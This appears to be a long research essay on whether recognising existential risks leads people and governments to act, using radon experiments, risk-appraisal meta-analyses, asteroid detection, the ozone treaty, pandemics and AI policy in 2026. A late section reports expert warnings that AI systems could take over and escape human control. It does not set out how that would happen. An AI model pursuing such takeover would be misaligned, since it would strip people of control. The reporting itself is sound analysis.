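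That is a large omission, since many people who expect a short dangerous period expect it because of AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from those that come with a single transition. A superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but if it doesn't, the danger may not return every century, and the AI might even protect humanity from other threats. The writer puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-run survival at 5 or 10%, and admits that this is a subjective judgement.

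In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that even a 1% probability would be enough, because a small chance of an enormous future can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The table suggests that this depends on how enormous the future is. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to two centuries of danger followed by a risk of 0.1%, and 99% to constant risk. The action is then worth about 0.26v, less than three times its value under constant risk. If the later risk is 0.01%, the action is worth about 1.7v, or 17 times its value under constant risk.

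Thorstad answers on his blog that the scenarios with the largest benefits are also the hardest to believe. They require the risk to be very high now, to fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to give all of that a 1% probability without a detailed argument. Otherwise, he argues, anyone could invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time, and demand that we plan around it. Chappell replies that people can reasonably disagree about which scenarios are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad shouldn't treat his own starting point as the default.

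This dispute doesn't matter to someone who cares only about people now alive. For them, extinction means the loss of 8 billion lives however long humanity would otherwise have lasted, so the loss doesn't shrink as the risk grows. If the risk is 20% instead of 1%, removing a tenth of it is 20 times as valuable. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefit to people now alive.

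## Whether raising awareness of a risk changes behaviour

Researchers have rarely tracked what people do after they come to recognise an existential risk. But health psychologists have spent decades trying to get people to protect themselves from smaller dangers, such as flu and indoor pollution, and have often tested whether it helps to tell people how serious the danger is.

### From hearing of a danger to acting on it

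The psychologist Neil Weinstein built the idea that recognition comes first into the precaution adoption process model, which he proposed in 1988 and later revised with Peter Sandman. Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008), in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, list seven stages:

1. unaware of the issue
2. aware of it, but has never thought about acting
3. undecided about acting
4. decided not to act
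5. decided to act
6. acting
7. keeping it up.

Deciding not to act is a stage that leads to no later stage. People who do act usually go through the other stages in order, sometimes very quickly, and people can return to an earlier stage. Recognition comes somewhere between having heard of the danger and deciding to act.

Many people have heard of a danger but never considered doing anything about it. In a 1986 survey of a region with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, most respondents could answer more than half of the questions on a test about the gas. Yet half of those who knew what radon was had never thought about testing their own homes. Presumably, most people have likewise heard of the danger from asteroids but never thought about acting on it.

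Weinstein and colleagues suggest that different things influence people at different stages of responding to a risk. News coverage can make people aware of an issue and get them to form an opinion, but has much less influence after that. The decision whether to act depends more on how likely and severe people think the harm is, whether they think the precaution works, and what others are doing. Once they have decided to act, they need time, money, instructions and reminders. People who have decided against acting are especially hard to persuade, because they are often well informed and tend to dispute whatever challenges their decision. A poll that finds someone unconcerned about a risk may not show whether she has considered and dismissed it or never thought about it.

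### An experiment on radon

Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, tested the model in Columbus, Ohio, where about 70% of homes had more radon than the US government considered acceptable. Radon causes more lung cancer than anything except smoking. Of the homeowners who qualified when recruiters phoned, 29.2% had already tested for radon, two-thirds had heard of it but not tested, and only 3.8% had never heard of it, so ignorance of radon was not the main obstacle to testing.

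Participants first watched a six-minute video on the basics of radon. The researchers kept only those who were then undecided about testing their homes or had decided to test but not yet done so, and randomly divided them into four groups. All four groups received a letter that mentioned where to buy a test kit, and the control group received only the letter. One group also received a five-minute video about high radon levels in local homes. Another received a five-minute video on how to buy and use a kit, with a form for ordering one for $7. A third received both videos and the form. Nine or ten weeks later, the researchers phoned participants to find out what they had done. The final sample was 1,897.

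| Starting stage and outcome | Control | Risk video | Help with testing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: decided to test, or ordered a test | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided: ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Had decided to test: ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

Among people who had already decided to test, help quadrupled the share who ordered a kit, while the risk video made no clear difference. The risk video persuaded many undecided people that they should test, but without help almost none of them ordered a kit.

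These results partly support the idea that people must recognise a risk before they act on it. When undecided people received help, adding the risk video raised orders from 10.1% to 18.7%, so a greater sense of danger mattered to them. But help alone led 36.4% of undecided people to decide to test, about twice the share in the control group, even though the video on testing did not discuss how common or serious high radon levels were. People who received only help came to see the risk as slightly lower. The researchers imagine them reasoning that if testing is so simple and cheap, they might as well do it. A precaution can therefore become more attractive without the danger seeming any greater. Still, all of these people had heard of radon and had just watched a video about it, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a danger they know nothing about.

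If deciding and ordering are separate steps, the chance that an undecided person orders a kit should be the chance of taking the first step multiplied by the chance of taking the second. For people who received only help, this gives

0.364 × 0.325 ≈ 11.8%

which is close to the 10.1% who ordered one. For people who received both videos, it gives 19.5%, compared with an actual figure of 18.7%. The researchers thought this agreement impressive, but they did the calculation only for the two groups that received help. It also works for the risk video alone, where it predicts 4.3% and 3.5% ordered. It does badly for the control group, where it predicts 1.5% and 5.1% ordered, although that 5.1% was only about seven people.

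A risk message also has more effect on a public that is mostly undecided, provided that someone makes it easy to act. When the experiment began, 71% of participants had already decided to test. Among the homeowners whom recruiters first phoned, undecided people outnumbered those who had decided to test by more than two to one. If each group in that mix responded at the same rate as in the experiment, about 16% would order a kit with help alone and 23% with both videos, compared with 26% and 31% in the experiment's own mix.

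People partly resisted the risk message. They heard that 73% of homes in their community had high radon levels, but on average they put the chance for their own home at 54%. They also raised their estimates more for their neighbours' homes than for their own. Extinction leaves less room for this kind of optimism, because it would kill everyone.

The researchers say they have not proved that people pass through distinct stages. They also did not test whether describing the risk before offering help works better than the reverse order. More than three-quarters of the participants were college graduates, and few precautions are as easy as ordering a $7 kit.

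### Feeling more at risk

*Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) pooled many experiments on risk appraisal, which covers how likely and how severe a person thinks a threat is and how much they worry about it. Raising risk appraisal changed people's intentions by d = 0.31 across 217 tests and their behaviour by d = 0.23 across 93 tests.

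The statistic d is the difference between the average scores of treated and untreated people, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and you pick one treated and one untreated person at random. The chance that the treated person scores higher is

Φ(0.23/√2) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. So a person who has come to feel more at risk outscores one who hasn't about 56% of the time, when pure chance would give 50%. For intentions the figure is about 59%.

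The effects were larger when people also came to believe that the precaution works and that they could take it. When experimenters raised these beliefs along with risk appraisal, intentions changed by d = 0.98 and behaviour by d = 0.45. For behaviour, this means a treated person would outscore an untreated one about 62% of the time. Some of the larger effect may come from these beliefs alone. A later review of 204 experimental tests, *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016), found that strengthening people's belief that they are able to act changed behaviour by d = 0.47. The effect was 0.38 for changing their attitudes and 0.36 for changing their sense of what others do or approve of. A greater sense of danger had the smallest effect of the four, though the comparison is rough because the two reviews drew on different experiments.

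Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that succeeded in raising risk appraisal. This makes sense for testing whether feeling at risk changes behaviour, but a campaigner must first make people feel at risk, and many messages fail to do that.

In *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, Parsons, Newby and French (2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials of risk messages about vaccination and pooled 16 of them, whether or not the messages had raised risk appraisal. On average, the messages raised risk appraisal only slightly (d = 0.161). Their effects on intentions (0.138) and actual vaccination (0.043) could both easily have been chance. Parsons and colleagues report that Sheeran and colleagues had found a larger effect on vaccination, 0.33, in experiments that successfully raised risk appraisal. The messages in the pooled trials may therefore have had little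 effect on vaccination largely because they barely changed how people saw the danger.

The estimate for actual vaccination is very uncertain. It is based on nine comparisons involving about 2,000 people, and plausible values range from −0.34 to 0.43, so the messages could have had a useful benefit or caused harm. Parsons and colleagues judged 15 of the 18 trials to have a high risk of bias, often because the reports left out how researchers had assigned people to groups. In some trials the control group also received information about the disease, which would make the messages look less effective than they were. Thirteen of the trials tested risk messages without trying to change efficacy beliefs, the addition most likely to help.

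### Information compared with easier access

Other interventions may change behaviour more than telling people about a danger. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compares interventions using meta-analyses from health, environmental behaviour and other fields. It gives the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. An odds ratio of 2 doubles these odds to 6 to 7, a 46% chance. The last column of the table applies the paper's average odds ratios to a precaution that 30% of people would take anyway.

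| What the intervention tries to change | Average odds ratio | Share who would act, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 32% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 38% |
| Emotions, such as fear | 1.60 | 41% |
| Perceptions of what others do | 2.20 | 49% |
| Social support | 2.53 | 52% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 53% |
| Access | 4.89 | 68% |

Improving access means making the behaviour easier, for example by offering transport to a vaccination site or opening one nearby. Albarracín and colleagues report that such measures roughly double vaccination rates, while informing people about vaccines or correcting false information has practically no effect.

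Effects varied widely around the averages. Taxing alcohol, which counts as reducing access, had a very large effect on drinking, while giving women small business loans barely changed their control over household spending. People also face different obstacles. A lecture on vaccines won't help someone who already wants one but can't get to a clinic, though people who have never heard of the disease need information before a nearby clinic is of any use to them. Albarracín and colleagues accept that people need some basic information about an unfamiliar behaviour. They also found that changing beliefs had a small effect on environmental behaviour, so they think campaigns that stress the dangers of climate change are insufficient but not misguided.

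Some access measures work without changing anyone's mind. For instance, more people become organ donors when the form makes donation the default. The form's designers had recognised a shortage of organs, but people who kept the default need not have thought about it. This is evidence that the public's behaviour can change before it recognises a problem, at least when somebody else can redesign the choice.

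Legal penalties performed poorly on average, but the review concerns penalties meant to change the behaviour of individuals. Even among these, vaccination mandates worked in many places during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments would probably have to rely on laws to reduce many existential risks, and a safety rule for a few companies or laboratories is easier to enforce than a rule for millions of people.

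### Worried people who do not prepare

Researchers on floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards have struggled to show that people who see a greater risk consistently do more to prepare for it, a problem they call the risk perception paradox. Anderson, Moure and colleagues say in *Risk tolerance as a complementary concept to risk perception of natural hazards* that the paradox remains largely unresolved. They note that people who see a greater risk are usually more motivated to act, so the paradox is only that the link is unreliable.

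Raising awareness of a risk may not change behaviour, because people can understand a risk and still decide to live with it. Someone who owns a house on a cliff may know about landslides but like the view. Others may see the danger as beyond their control or find the precaution too expensive. Anderson and colleagues asked residents of three rural areas in Scotland, Finland and Greece that faced hazards such as floods how much risk they would tolerate and whether they would actively support natural protective measures. In all three places, tolerance helped predict support even after the researchers accounted for how people perceived the risk. But the survey measured willingness at a single time, so it doesn't show that lowering people's tolerance would make them act.

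The way researchers ask about risk can also make precautions look unrelated to recognising it. Someone who has had a flu vaccination should think she is less likely to catch flu. If a survey asks only how likely she is to get it, she will seem to have been vaccinated without recognising the risk. Parsons and colleagues point out that researchers can avoid this by asking how likely people would be to get flu without the vaccine. Only 4 of their 18 trials used this kind of question.

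In a 2019 meta-analysis, Anne van Valkengoed and Linda Steg pooled 106 studies from 23 countries on how people adapt to hazards related to climate change. Knowledge and past experience of a hazard were only weakly related to taking precautions. People were more likely to take precautions if they believed the measures worked, felt able to carry them out, and saw others doing so. Negative feelings such as worry were also among the stronger predictors, which suggests that being troubled by a danger matters more than knowing about it.

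Perceiving a risk is only weakly related even to looking for information, which usually takes very little effort. *Impact of risk perception on emergency information seeking behavior*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived risk and information seeking during emergencies. If that figure is right, differences in perceived risk account for about 1% of the variation in information seeking.

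Most of this research on hazards compares people who already differ, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. For example, someone may come to believe in sandbags because they have already bought some. Albarracín and colleagues found that factors often looked more powerful in correlational studies than in experiments, and they suggest that people may adjust their stated attitudes to fit what they already do.

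### A talk on extinction from AI

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk on whether advanced AI would cause human extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares compare the answers 89 of them gave before and after the talk. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

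Most people (54 of 89) did not change their estimate after the talk, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend, and about half of those present are missing from the comparison. There was no control group, so Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice. Some people may also have wanted to agree with the speaker, though anonymous answers should have reduced that pressure. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the estimates are not forecasts of what will happen.

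More importantly, the surveys didn't measure behaviour. Even if the talk caused the whole rise, a person whose estimate rises from 50% to 57% has little new reason to act, because a 50% chance of extinction would already justify almost any effective precaution. In Weinstein's stages, many of these people may have been past the stage where hearing more about the danger would help. They might have needed something like the radon order form, such as a bill to support or an organisation to join. A follow-up survey could have asked whether anyone had written to a politician, given money or changed jobs.

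### From households to politics

A homeowner who tests for radon protects her family without needing anyone else's cooperation, so a campaign can truthfully tell her that testing works. Efficacy beliefs are harder to encourage honestly in politics, where one person can achieve little alone. Telling a citizen that her letter to a politician will prevent a pandemic would be misleading, but a campaigner can more honestly say that many people acting together have changed policy before.

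*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages about climate change on 31,324 people in the United States. It measured whether people would take actions such as committing to attend demonstrations or writing a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and the happiness and friendship that people can gain from taking part. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Another of the best messages, which had positive effects even among Republicans, appealed to the purity of America's natural wonders and warned that climate change was spoiling them, so describing a loss can also work.

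These results concern behaviour closer to political action than radon testing is, but most Americans already know about climate change and have many campaigns they can join. The message about successful campaigns would be hard to write for a danger that has no campaigns yet. A promise to attend a demonstration also takes no effort to make. In an earlier experiment in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues found that no message made people do more of an effortful task that got trees planted, and several made them do less.

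Small effects can sometimes matter more in politics than at home. If 1% of a politician's 500,000 constituents would write to her about a danger anyway, she would get 5,000 letters. An effect of d = 0.23 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, which would raise the total to roughly 7,500. This is optimistic because it assumes that a campaign makes every constituent feel more at risk and that the pooled result for health applies to letters. But politicians may notice 2,500 extra letters, whereas a homeowner who becomes slightly more inclined to test for radon but doesn't do it is no safer.

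The household experiments are least informative about officials. A minister has staff to handle inconveniences such as ordering a kit, and she may be able to reduce a risk for millions of people with one decision. Her equivalent of an order form might be a costed plan or a draft law, but the trials on radon and vaccination did not test anything of that kind.

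## What past and present dangers show about recognition and action

Evidence on how governments respond to threats to humanity has to come from history, because nobody can run a randomised trial on it. For a few dangers, we know who recognised them, how sure those people were, what anyone did and how long it took.

### Before anyone thought extinction possible

People have always told stories about the end of the world, but *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) argues that the idea of humanity dying out for good while the universe carries on is only a few centuries old. Ancient philosophers believed that whatever nature lost would eventually return. Lucretius, for example, wrote about humankind perishing but thought that our world would one day form again. By the 1600s, astronomers increasingly accepted that planets and suns could perish, but people assumed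 that other planets had inhabitants much like us, so they thought the loss of one world hardly mattered.

*Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) credits three sciences with helping people recognise that humanity could go extinct. Geology revealed that the Earth had a violent past, demography treated humanity as a single biological species that might be precarious, and probability theory gave people a way to reason about disasters that had never happened. In 1773 the French astronomer Joseph Lalande worked out how likely a comet was to hit the Earth, and some people that decade suggested ways to deflect one.

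The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) dates the first major search for near-Earth asteroids and comets to 1973, two hundred years after Lalande's calculation. Most of the delay came from limited technology, since Lalande's contemporaries could not have found a small, dark asteroid with their telescopes and had no rockets to move one. But scientists also lost interest in the 1830s, when they turned against catastrophes as explanations in geology and astronomy. Moynihan thinks this held back research on large-scale disasters for over a century. So experts can recognise a danger and then stop taking it seriously, without any evidence that it has gone away.

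*Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that Moynihan presents the discovery of extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason and never mentions eugenics in his 424-page book. The objection is a reason to be wary of the motives of some people who worried about humanity's future, but it doesn't affect the dates he gives.

His history supports the claim that nobody can deliberately prevent extinction without having the idea of it, but gives less support to the claim that nobody could have reduced the risk without that idea. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from plague areas wait a month outside the city. Quarantine slows many epidemics, including any that might kill everyone, and the officials who invented it lived four centuries before Lalande.

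### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues reported that a layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than expected. The metal is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth. Many geologists disagreed, and the idea became widely accepted only after researchers identified a huge buried crater in Mexico in the early 1990s.

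Astronomers had started looking for asteroids before the Alvarezes gave them a frightening reason to, and some of the equipment came from projects with other aims. According to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM*, Spacewatch, an Arizona programme that pioneered electronic searching in the 1980s, began as a statistical study of asteroids and comets throughout the solar system. A later search used a telescope the American military had developed to track satellites. People could develop these tools without worrying about asteroids, but it took worry to keep them pointed at the right part of the sky every night for decades.

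Official recognition came in the early 1990s, when Congress asked NASA how to find more of these objects. NASA's report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, described the yearly chance of a large impact as extremely small but the consequences as grave enough to prepare for. Astronomers believed that about 2,000 asteroids more than 1 km wide crossed the Earth's orbit, and they had found fewer than a tenth of them. The report put the average time between impacts of this size at more than 100,000 years, which makes the chance less than about 1 in 1,000 per century.

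That is far below the 30% chance of extinction that the median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey required before making prevention society's highest priority. But NASA was asking only for six telescopes, at about $50 million, and another $10 million to $15 million a year to run them. A small probability is enough to justify a cheap measure, and no industry stood to lose money if astronomers looked for asteroids.

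Even so, nobody built the network as NASA had planned it. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter, and Landis and colleagues say the collision gave the search significant impetus. Governments usually learn this kind of lesson from a disaster at home, but this time they learned it without anyone dying. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the asteroids and comets at least 1 km wide within ten years. NASA reached that goal at the end of 2010, about two years late, mostly by refitting old telescopes.

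In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target, to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. More than 60% were still undiscovered when Landis and colleagues wrote, after that deadline had passed. A space telescope designed for the job will launch in September 2027 at the earliest. The government missed its deadline by years even though it had recognised the danger in law.

The public had some part in this. Two popular films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998, and many people saw pictures of the scars on Jupiter. But astronomers, NASA officials and a few legislators did most of the work, and they would probably have needed much broader support if the search had cost a hundred times as much.

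In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing a spacecraft, DART, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that posed no danger. The collision cut the time Dimorphos takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour. ESA's *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission* (2026) calls Dimorphos the first object in the solar system whose orbit humans have changed. The European probe Hera reached it in late 2026, and Aviation Week's *Europe's HERA Validates NASA DART Mission's Asteroid Impact* (2026) reports that the first close-up images show DART left a massive crater. The test took place 42 years after the Alvarezes published their hypothesis.

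### The alert over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid two days after it had passed the Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that software named the asteroid 2024 YR4 the same day, and that monitoring systems calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. The astronomer who reported the asteroid did not know that it was unusual, and other observatories followed it up routinely.

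By late January 2025, the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. At that level, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) must notify the United Nations and the world's space agencies about any asteroid more than 10 metres across. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, put the chance at 1.3%. The chance rose to 3.1% on 18 February, but six days later IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) lowered it to 0.004%. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that observations in 2026 also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

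A rising probability of impact is to be expected in many false alarms, even though it sounds like growing danger. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere inside it. The chance of a hit is then about 1%. If better observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. It usually keeps rising until the strip no longer includes the Earth, then suddenly falls almost to zero.

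The network can estimate how often to expect such alarms. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once every 5,000 years, according to Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*. If one alert in a hundred at the 1% level is genuine, there should be about 100 alerts in that time, or

5,000 / 100 = one every 50 years

Officials can easily accept that. The alert also cost little to investigate. At least 63 observatories and other facilities contributed more than 500 observations, and nobody had to build a rocket or evacuate a city.

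The case suggests that once an institution exists, individuals don't have to recognise each new danger. Officials had agreed in advance what counted as worrying and whom to tell. This was useful in January 2025, when a new American administration had just taken office and did not know the procedures. But 2024 YR4 is only about 60 metres wide, so it could have devastated a city but could not have ended civilisation. The alert therefore tested the warning system, but not how governments would respond to an existential risk.

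### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages plants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They had a chemical mechanism and a calculation, but nobody had observed the damage.

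Many Americans quickly stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978. The change was fairly easy because a pump or a different gas worked nearly as well. Other uses of CFCs continued to grow, and the chemical industry resisted wider controls.

The scientific estimates also became less alarming for a while. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. Then in May 1985 three British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. The computer models had not predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether the cause was chlorine, air currents or the Sun.

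Governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. A research aircraft was still flying through the hole from southern Chile as the diplomats met, and its evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible came out after they had signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that they had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. It probably influenced them anyway. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the treaty, and industrialised countries stopped making nearly all CFCs by 1996.

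Governments agreed the treaty on CFCs thirteen years after the warning, before the science was certain. This is good evidence that a government can act on a danger it is unsure about. But the conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest expected to be able to sell substitutes. People could also connect the danger to skin cancer, which they already feared. An American government analysis found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same, so the country had less temptation than usual to leave the cuts to others.

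The Montreal Protocol also limited global warming, because the main CFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing five or six times as much warming pollution each year as the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, aimed to prevent. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that unchecked growth in CFCs would have made the world about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, partly because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon dioxide. That figure assumes that CFC use would have kept growing by 3% a year, which is uncertain over such a long period.

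Scientists had known since 1975 that CFCs warm the climate, and the preamble to the Montreal Protocol mentions it, so the treaty's climate benefit was not entirely accidental. But a government that cared nothing about the climate would still have had good reason to sign, to protect the ozone layer. The treaty therefore counts against the claim that a risk falls only if someone sets out to reduce it.

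The phase-out of CFCs also shows the limits of unintended protection. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but still strongly warm the climate. Protecting ozone gave governments no reason to restrict hydrofluorocarbons, and they agreed to do so only in 2016, when they adopted an amendment to protect the climate.

### Pandemics

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics before 2020. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks since 2008, and a government exercise in 2016 showed that its plans could not cope with a severe outbreak. In September 2019, an expert board set up by WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. WHO later estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

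Officials had recognised the danger, in the sense that they had written it into plans, and had made some preparations. Much of this work was for the wrong disease. The official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for influenza and could not easily adapt its plans to a coronavirus. Other preparations had lapsed. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade face masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them.

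Experience seems to have prompted more preparation than warnings did. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease more lethal than COVID-19, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country was testing people on a large scale weeks before most others. This fits Kates's finding that people on flood plains prepared for the floods they remembered. If people prepare mainly for what they remember, they may not prepare enough for a pandemic worse than any on record.

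But work on smaller dangers helped against Covid-19. American researchers trying to make a vaccine against MERS had found a way to hold a coronavirus protein in the right shape, and several Covid-19 vaccines used that method. The researchers had to think coronaviruses were worth studying, but they didn't have to foresee Covid-19.

After Covid-19, governments could hardly have failed to recognise the risk of a pandemic. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide. The International Monetary Fund had estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by 2024, enough to fund about 400 years of preparedness at that price. Yet by the end of 2024, a new international fund to help poorer countries prepare had raised only about $3 billion in total.

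The United States then withdrew some of the existing funding. In August 2025 it cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. It was also WHO's largest donor, and after it decided to leave, WHO cut its proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 by a fifth, to $4.2 billion. WHO's remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but they put off the difficult question of how to share virus samples and vaccines.

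The pandemic killed millions of people and disrupted nearly everyone's life, yet spending on prevention was falling again within about five years. Politicians' incentives to favour relief over preparedness, along with the ordinary fading of memory, explain this better than ignorance does.

### Artificial intelligence in late 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than humans. For decades few people in government took much notice. The one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023 made them somewhat more attentive. Six months later, 28 countries acknowledged at a summit in Britain that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the British and American governments set up institutes to test it.

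The warnings have since become more urgent. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, said in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who shared the stage with him, said that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

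Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation but was speaking for himself, put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, also reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he admits few people share this view. If one takeover in four killed everyone, a 10% risk of takeover would mean a 1 in 40 chance of extinction. That meets even the strictest threshold calculated earlier, for a measure that costs $100 billion and removes only 0.01% of the risk. Even a much lower risk could justify a great deal of action.

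As of 4 December, the US Congress had still passed no law setting binding safety standards for the most advanced AI. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks" and that the companies' commitments were only voluntary. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had by then approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor. One of the new bills would in effect formalise the administration's existing practice of approving models before release. States have passed their own laws, and the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

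Three serious bills were under discussion by then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply before the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. If that forecast is right, a response as fast as the one to CFCs would come more than a decade too late.

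### A six-week delay

A company can act faster than a legislature. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect it from theft. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay. The company had recognised a danger and acted before anything went wrong, even though the delay put it at some disadvantage. Amodei points out, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that leading American companies are rarely more than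 a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that his group's model gives a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

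Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is shorter than a six-week delay, but it applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that keeping the promise would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September of the value of gaining "an extra year or two", and 37 days is about a tenth of one year.

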